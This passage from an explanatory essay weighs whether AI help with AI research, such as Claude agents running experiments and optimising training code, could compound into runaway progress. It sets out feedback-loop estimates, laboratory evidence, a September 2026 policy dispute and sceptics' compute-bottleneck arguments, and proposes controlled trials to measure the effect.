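A loop weaker than 1 still speeds up research. At a strength of 0.56, each gain in efficiency leads to another gain 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the original gain. If a laboratory kept adding people and computers at a steady rate, its algorithms would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop, but the pace would then level off.

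### How firm the "not yet" is

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and small changes can reverse the result. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is a tenfold increase. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, below the estimated 9 percent.

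The 9 percent is also an average over a year or more in which the models changed a great deal. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising.

Other errors would mean that the loop is weaker than estimated. The survey probably overstated the gain. It also asked about people's own output, while research depends on computing for experiments as well. Research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If laboratories now put in much more effort for the same progress, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

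The 15 percent threshold also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to build still better models. In a fuller version of the model, the strengths of the loops add up. With the research loop at 0.56, the financial loops would need to supply another 0.44 to reach a total of 1. Johansen and Sornette's model of knowledge and capital works similarly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower and have not yet estimated them.

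It is therefore a reasonable best guess that the loop is still too weak, but the evidence for this is thin. Some evidence from outside the companies suggests faster progress. The website Globaia, citing a METR assessment of Anthropic dated 5 November 2026, reports METR's estimate that progress at one laboratory has about doubled. METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

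Even a doubling caused entirely by AI would not imply runaway growth, because in the formula above, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace but does not increase it further. More chips and more researchers could also explain some of the increase.

### The case for a coming runaway

In their essay on Claude's role at Anthropic, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark give one of the fullest arguments that the loop will become much stronger. They accept that people still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, but they argue that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Most of the work is making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, they expect "compounding acceleration", because each researcher can direct far more work than before.

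This argument establishes a large speed-up but not a compounding one. If choosing directions is 5 percent of the work and people still do it, the formula limits the speed-up to a factor of 20. That would transform the industry, but progress would stop accelerating as the speed-up approached that limit, unless people also got better at choosing.

Their stronger claim is that judgment may be one more skill that models lack for a time and then acquire. Anthropic offers three kinds of evidence:

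- In a standard test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Someone else sets the goal in this test, so it measures execution.
- Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.
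- Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. The best model of November 2025 had managed 51 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the 64 percent as evidence for acceleration, but it comes only from moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is still evidence of better judgment, though the judge was itself a Claude model.

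In May 2026 Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both dates fall within the period in which Vinge expected superhuman intelligence, which ends in 2030. But Cunningham and colleagues, replying to Good, point out that a machine able to build its successor does not guarantee runaway improvement.

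### The September dispute

By September 2026 the argument had become public and political. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader slowdown. In its own report that month, the company wrote that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that faster progress was creating new dangers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that he called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

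President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. In the replies that Ghaffary reports, people disagreed mostly about what to do, and no one addressed how strong the feedback is.

The people who warn of a runaway are worth listening to because they can see results that outsiders cannot. But they also run or work for companies that benefit when investors expect their products to soon become far more powerful, so their warnings can't replace measurements.

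### The case against

The sceptics' best technical argument is that better algorithms may be of no use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, the smaller of A and T multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used in training. If T is fixed at 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing unless T also rises.

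The real relationship is probably less strict, but some evidence points this way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that recent algorithmic progress has been about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones.

Laboratories behave as if computing were scarce. In August 2026, security restrictions forced OpenAI to cut the computing it used for training experiments on its most advanced models by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI reports that experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing.

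AI may also improve some parts of a model much more than others. Suppose training requires two processes and the resources they use add up, so overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both processes start at an efficiency of 10, A is 5. If AI then makes the second process a hundred times more efficient, A rises only to 9.9, and it cannot pass 10 until the first process improves. This is Amdahl's law applied to the model instead of the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" because progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stalls.

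AI will likely make the fastest improvements where a program can check the result, such as in making code run faster. An acceleration could therefore stay narrow. Models might keep getting better at optimising algorithms and proving theorems, as they did with the Erdős problems, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. It could still widen if, for example, a narrow system discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

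Both those who expect a runaway and the sceptics predict a period of rapid progress, so a rising benchmark or a busier laboratory cannot show which side is right. The two sides disagree about how the effect of each new capability point on research will change. If a runaway is coming, that effect should rise above the threshold of about 15 percent and stay there from one model to the next. If the sceptics are right, it should fall again as limits on computing, data or human review slow research.

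The most direct test would be a randomised trial inside a laboratory, which would have to be repeated with each new generation of model. Similar teams would get the same computing budget but different generations of model, and evaluators would count only efficiency improvements that also held up in a full-size training run. To check on the computing bottleneck more cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

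They also want companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents, because the return to research depends on how fast each of these grows. Anthropic plans to publish its automation figures regularly and to give outside evaluators access comparable to its staff's. Those evaluators could run such a trial to measure how much faster the research goes, which the index alone cannot do.
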